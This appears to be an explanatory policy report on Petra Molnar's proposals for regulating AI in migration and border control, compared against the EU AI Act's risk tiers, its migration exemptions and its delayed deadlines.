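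Canada launched a public register of the federal government's AI systems in 2025, seven years after Gill and Molnar asked for one. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports entries from 42 institutions on more than 400 systems. The government describes this first version as a "minimum viable product" and promises a public consultation in 2026 to improve it. Some entries are incomplete. Officials compiled the register from existing material, some of which was public only because someone had already asked for it through access-to-information requests or parliamentary questions.

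Tao (2025) argues in *Fair Process*, a master's thesis in law, that judges struggle to review automated immigration decisions for fairness when nobody has properly explained how the process worked. He recommends writing procedural protections into Canada's immigration statute. The present directive is government policy, which is easier to change than a statute.

### Greece, and how rarely anyone does the assessment

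In 2022, civil society groups including Homo Digitalis asked the Hellenic Data Protection Authority to investigate two systems that the Greek migration ministry had for refugee camps. Centaur is a surveillance system, and Hyperion uses identity cards and fingerprints to control who enters and leaves the camps. A member of Homo Digitalis had helped edit Molnar's 2020 report.

In April 2024 the authority fined the ministry €175,000. It found that the ministry's data protection impact assessments were incomplete and that the ministry hadn't cooperated properly with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to comply with the law.

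A data protection assessment is narrower than the human rights assessment Molnar wants, but the Greek case tests the same idea. An independent regulator examined a border system and found serious failings, but only after the ministry had introduced it. EU data protection law allows regulators to ban the processing of personal data, but the Greek authority chose a fine and a deadline instead. Regulators may be reluctant to switch off a system that guards a camp full of people, even when they have the power to do so.

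Full human rights assessments are much rarer. In Verfassungsblog's *Human Rights and Digital Border Governance* (2025), Ben Hayes calls them "vastly underutilised" and writes that evidence of them in this field is "vanishingly thin", apart from a few annexes to European Commission documents. They need specialists, money and long consultations, and the best-known toolkit for digital projects is 261 pages long. Hayes suggests merging the assessments that governments already do, because the methods overlap, but he warns that checklists could ruin the exercise.

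There are too few examples to show whether the 2023 procedure prevents harm. Hayes also describes how emergency powers can let a government deploy technology quickly without the usual checks, which could include this assessment. In recent years, at least eleven countries have declared full or local emergencies, or something similar, over migration.

### Can Molnar still rely on safeguards?

In 2018, Molnar was mostly advising a government that was going to use the technology anyway. In the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Citizen Lab, international human rights program explore dangers*, she says such tools must respect basic human rights principles "so they do good and not harm". In an explainer on the report, law students Lowenstein and McKenzie describe its aim as a human rights-focused system for reviewing, designing and buying automated tools.

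By 2026, Molnar was complaining that people discussing tech policy avoid talking about deaths at borders and prefer to talk about "risk assessments, proportionality, safeguards, and bias audits". The procedure she had proposed with McGregor three years earlier consisted largely of the first three.

One way to reconcile the two is to read her as objecting to assessments that never stop anything. Hayes similarly says that the findings should determine whether a government uses a technology at all. This works well for the visa tool, because if an assessor finds that it treats some nationalities unfairly and nobody can fix it, rejecting the tool protects those applicants completely. McGregor and Molnar would only need to let the overseer block a system's purchase as well as suspend its use.

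A proportionality test works less well for a surveillance tower, because the assessor usually accepts the government's aim and considers only whether the harm is out of proportion to it. If the aim is to stop people crossing without permission, the assessor considers whether the tower helps and whether a less harmful measure would work as well. Molnar's 2026 article rejects that aim, and an assessor can't change the border policy behind a tower, even with the power to refuse the tower itself.

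Still, the assessor could refuse much. Hayes points out that some rights cannot be balanced against other interests. For example, states may never send people back to persecution or torture, so nothing can justify technology that enables them to do it. The evidence on how many extra deaths towers cause is weak, which would count against a tower if the state had the burden of proving it safe.

In their 2023 study, McGregor and Molnar already put safeguards second. They first ask states to replace border policies built on security and exclusion with ones based on human rights, and they warn that protections around the technology will be "insufficient" unless governments address the reasons it spreads. Molnar's later article is therefore less of a reversal than it looks, although she now sounds much less hopeful about what reform can achieve. Her procedure could still protect a visa applicant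 from a bad score even if a government kept its exclusionary policies, but it would protect someone crossing the desert only if the assessor were willing to reject a surveillance tower.

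## How do her proposals differ from risk-based regulation?

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for riskier uses of a technology, ranging from no duties to a ban. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies this approach to AI. Molnar's coalition tried to amend the draft, so the final text shows how many of its demands legislators accepted.

### How the Act sorts AI

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the AI Act's four risk categories. The Act bans practices that pose an "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring (rating people's general trustworthiness from their behaviour). High-risk systems may operate if their suppliers and users meet certain duties. Companies that run some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The remaining systems face no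 requirements. While preparing the law, the Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of all AI systems.

The high-risk list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* has four entries on migration. They cover AI that authorities use:

- as "polygraphs or similar tools";
- to assess whether someone entering the EU poses a security, health or irregular-migration risk;
- to help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
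- to detect, recognise or identify people, other than by checking their travel documents.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the supplier of a listed system to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make sure that a human can oversee it. For most listed uses, the supplier then certifies its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that outside assessors currently have a role only for the listed biometric systems. The Act also requires a public authority to assess a listed system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

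The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of an officer questioning a traveller at an airport while software analyses the answers and rates their credibility. The AI Act classifies this lie detector as high-risk rather than banning it. It does ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A border agency may therefore use software to read travellers' emotions, but not those of its own officers.

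Classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make it lawful under other laws. The Act's preamble applies this to polygraphs specifically, so a court could still find that an airport lie detector breaches data protection or asylum law.

### A different first question

Under the Act, a high-risk system can run once the supplier and the authority have met their duties, whereas Molnar first asks whether the system should exist.

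Under the 2023 procedure that McGregor and Molnar proposed, the ministry would have to show that nothing less intrusive than the visa-scoring tool, such as hiring more officers, would shorten the queue. For the Act's rights assessment, the ministry has to describe how and for how long it will use the tool, who could be harmed, how staff will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. It could complete this assessment honestly without explaining why it needs the tool. EU data protection law does require the processing of personal data to be necessary, but a ministry can apply that test only to its use of data, not to the policy itself.

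Molnar doesn't reject risk tiers, though. In her 2022 brief for the German Marshall Fund, she credited the EU's draft AI Act with recognising migration technologies as high-risk and "opening space for discussion" about how to regulate them. Besides the bans, she wanted a longer high-risk list and more attention to systemic racism.

In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, wrote that a risk-proportionate approach would itself require some prohibitions. On this view, a ban is the top tier of risk-based regulation, and the disagreement is about which uses belong in that tier and who has to prove it.

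### What the coalition asked for and what it got

Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (May 2022) proposed amendments to the EU AI Act. EDRi's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* expanded these demands. Access Now, EDRi, a network for undocumented migrants and the Refugee Law Lab drafted the statement together, and more than 160 organisations and 30 individuals signed it. The lab signed, but Molnar did not sign in her own name. EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2023) then presented the main demands to the public while the European Parliament was negotiating its position on the Act.

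The coalition was not consistent about what it meant by risk assessment. In the joint statement, it asked for a ban on all automated risk assessments and profiling of people on the move, but on the campaign page it asked only for a ban on systems "drawing on personal and sensitive data", an unclear phrase Molnar had already used in her brief.

| What the coalition wanted | What the law contains |
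|---|---|
| A ban on profiling and individual risk assessment | High-risk; banned only if it amounts to social scoring or predicts crime solely from a person's profile or personality |
| A ban on AI polygraphs | High-risk |
| A ban on forecasts used to stop migration, with other migration forecasts high-risk | Neither, if the forecast identifies nobody |
| A full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, including at borders | A ban on live use by police in public spaces, with exceptions; border control falls outside it and is high-risk |
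| A longer high-risk list, including border surveillance and other biometric identification | Largely granted |
| The same rules for AI in the EU's migration databases | Covered, but existing systems have until the end of 2030 |
| Published impact assessments and a public register | Assessments required, but no duty to publish them in full; the migration section of the register is closed to the public |

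The coalition had the least success on forecasting. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have classified systems that forecast migration movements as high-risk, but the final law left them off the high-risk list. The European Commission confirms that software for anticipating migration flows falls outside the list if no one can be identified from its data.

The Act treats group statistics differently when an agency applies them to individuals. Suppose an agency calculates how often travellers on each route overstay, then uses those rates to decide which named passengers to search. Both steps together count as high-risk, even if a simple program with fixed rules does the second. The Act therefore covers predictions that single out a passenger, but not forecasts used to send a patrol boat to meet a dinghy, the use Molnar most wanted to stop.

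Border surveillance was the coalition's clearest gain. The final list includes an entry for detecting people at borders, which the original draft lacked. The European Commission says this entry covers surveillance towers and drones that alert patrols to people approaching. A system that looks for people in distress at sea falls outside the list if it alerts only rescuers. Two drones with identical cameras could therefore face different rules if their suppliers declared different purposes. The distinction is sensible as long as somebody checks who receives the alerts.

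The law's ban on facial recognition is much narrower than the coalition's. It covers police identifying people in real time in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. The preamble excludes border control areas from these spaces, so cameras that scan faces at a crossing point are high-risk rather than banned. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but governments can drop this check in migration cases if it is disproportionate under their law.

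### The closed register and the exemptions

Authorities must register their high-risk migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. The European Commission's *Article 49* limits access to the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems.

The migration entries also contain less information than those for other high-risk systems. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that a supplier doesn't have to describe the data its system uses or how the system works, and that an authority doesn't have to file a summary of its rights assessment. The European Commission's *Annex 8* exempts the instructions for use as well.

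The supervising authority receives the results of the rights assessment separately, but refused visa applicants and journalists can't look up whether the consulate uses a score. The Act does give people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them, and authorities are supposed to tell people when they use such a system. Those rights help individuals who have received a decision, but they don't let outsiders compare systems or notice if five countries bought the same faulty tool.

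The Act exempts systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that screens travellers for its own purposes can use this exemption, but a border police force that uses a tool for ordinary immigration checks can't avoid the Act by calling the tool a security system. Governments have a strong incentive to claim the exemption for disputed systems, and secrecy makes the claim hard to contest.

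The migration databases were the last big dispute. They include Eurodac, the Schengen Information System (shared police and border alerts), and ETIAS, which screens visitors who don't need a visa. EDRi put their planned capacity at more than 300 million records and called the draft's treatment of them a "blanket exemption". Legislators replaced that exemption with a deadline. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components in place before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The Act's bans already apply to them. If the software that matched Negasi's fingerprints counts as AI, the high-risk duties will apply to it about ten years after Molnar published his story.

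### What applies in December 2026

Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for everything on the migration list. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

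Systems that public authorities already use by December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The European Parliament and Council apply this grace period to each design rather than each machine, so if one surveillance tower is in service before the cut-off, a border agency can keep buying identical towers under the old rules until 2030.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not the registration duty. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce the duty without those rules.

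The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Neither concerns migration. Bans also depend on enforcement, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

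The legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities. The delay is the Act's sharpest difference from a moratorium, because it let the systems run before the safeguards applied, whereas Molnar would have stopped them until the safeguards were ready.

### The case for tiers

Risk tiers have serious advantages, and the most obvious is proportion. The Commission's explanatory memorandum for the 2021 proposal of the AI Act shows that it considered imposing the same duties on all AI but chose to concentrate on high risks. Border agencies use plenty of routine software. A program that sorts documents into folders doesn't need as much scrutiny as a lie detector, and regulators who have to inspect both will have less time for the lie detector. The moratorium Molnar proposed in 2020, read literally, would have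 stopped the use of both.

The Commission reviews the Act's lists every year and can add a high-risk use without new legislation if the use falls within an existing area, such as migration, and is at least as risky as those already listed. It could add migration forecasts this way. A new ban would require amending the Act.

Lists also give suppliers some certainty. A company can read the migration entries and see that its visa-scoring system is covered. Predicting whether an assessor will decide that the system undermines "the essence of a right", which is part of McGregor and Molnar's test for a ban, would be much harder. The Act's certainty is still limited, because in May 2026, nearly two years after the law took effect, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

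Bans are also politically difficult because the national governments that run the borders have to approve EU laws. When the Commission consulted them in 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. A bill that banned their visa scoring might well have failed, leaving migrants without even the high-risk duties. Campaigners who accept this can still ask for bans, since asking for more may be how they got surveillance towers onto the high-risk list.

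### The critics' answer

Rights-based critics reply that better record-keeping by suppliers won't reduce some harms. EDRi argues that certain uses pose risks which "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". An article on Verfassungsblog points out that the Act acknowledges how vulnerable migrants are but prohibits none of the systems specific to migration.

The lie detector supports this argument, because most of the travellers it flags would still be honest even with logs, documentation and a human overseer. The argument is weaker for visa scores, where good data and independent testing could remove much of the harm. The high-risk tier would achieve much of what Molnar wants for these scores if outsiders did the testing and the public could read the results.

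The European Commission's 2026 review shows a problem with how the risk tiers handle missing evidence. The Commission received 547 responses to its consultation, slightly more than 10% of which proposed new bans. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission declined for now, citing a "lack of empirical evidence" that high-risk status was insufficient, and marked the subject for further consideration.

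But the high-risk duties hadn't started, so nobody could have shown that they were failing. Nobody will be able to until at least December 2027, or possibly 2030 for border agencies' existing systems. Under Molnar's moratorium, the agency would have to supply the evidence before using the machines. The Commission had a fair point that it was too early to judge the rules, but that doesn't justify leaving the machines available in the meantime.

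The review also looked at 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, drawn from a database that relies mostly on media coverage and that the Commission acknowledged was incomplete. Border systems are less likely to appear in it because the public can't see the register, and a person kept out of Europe by a score may not know that the score exists. Statewatch's *Automating authority* makes the related complaint that the EU is building infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view.

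The two new bans suggest that the Act can be adapted quickly. The review identified sexual deepfakes as a possible gap in May 2026, and by July the Parliament and Council had adopted a law against them. But victims could see those images, and the press could try the apps. Harm at a border leaves less public evidence, so regulation that relies on reported incidents will tend to address it late.

Risk-based regulation can also miss uses that look minor. The European Commission exempts software that only transcribes or translates asylum interviews, because it treats this as preparation. Yet a mistranslated date can make a true story look inconsistent, and the officer who reads the transcript may never know about the error. This suggests that someone should test the software on the languages asylum seekers speak, which the exemption doesn't require, though few people would want to ban it.

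### Red lines beyond the EU

Molnar's approach has support at the UN. Tendayi Achiume, the special rapporteur on racism, argued in a 2020 report on digital borders that border technology can reinforce racial and xenophobic discrimination. Molnar recommends the report in her German Marshall Fund brief. Treating the harm as discrimination matters because a government can't excuse unlawful discrimination by showing that it affects few people, whereas a regulator can accept a small risk of a technical fault.

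Calls for bans have also spread beyond migration. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, former politicians and others launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons. Molnar's proposed bans would fit most easily under mass surveillance, but they are much more specific.

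In the United States, some legislators want proof of safety before companies release the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is not law but would require government approval before release. Like Molnar's moratorium, the Act would put the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. But it deals with what models can do, while Molnar is concerned with how states use AI on people. A visa score could come from a simple statistical formula that a frontier-model regulator would never examine, and a border agency could still use a model that had passed every safety test to sort asylum claims.
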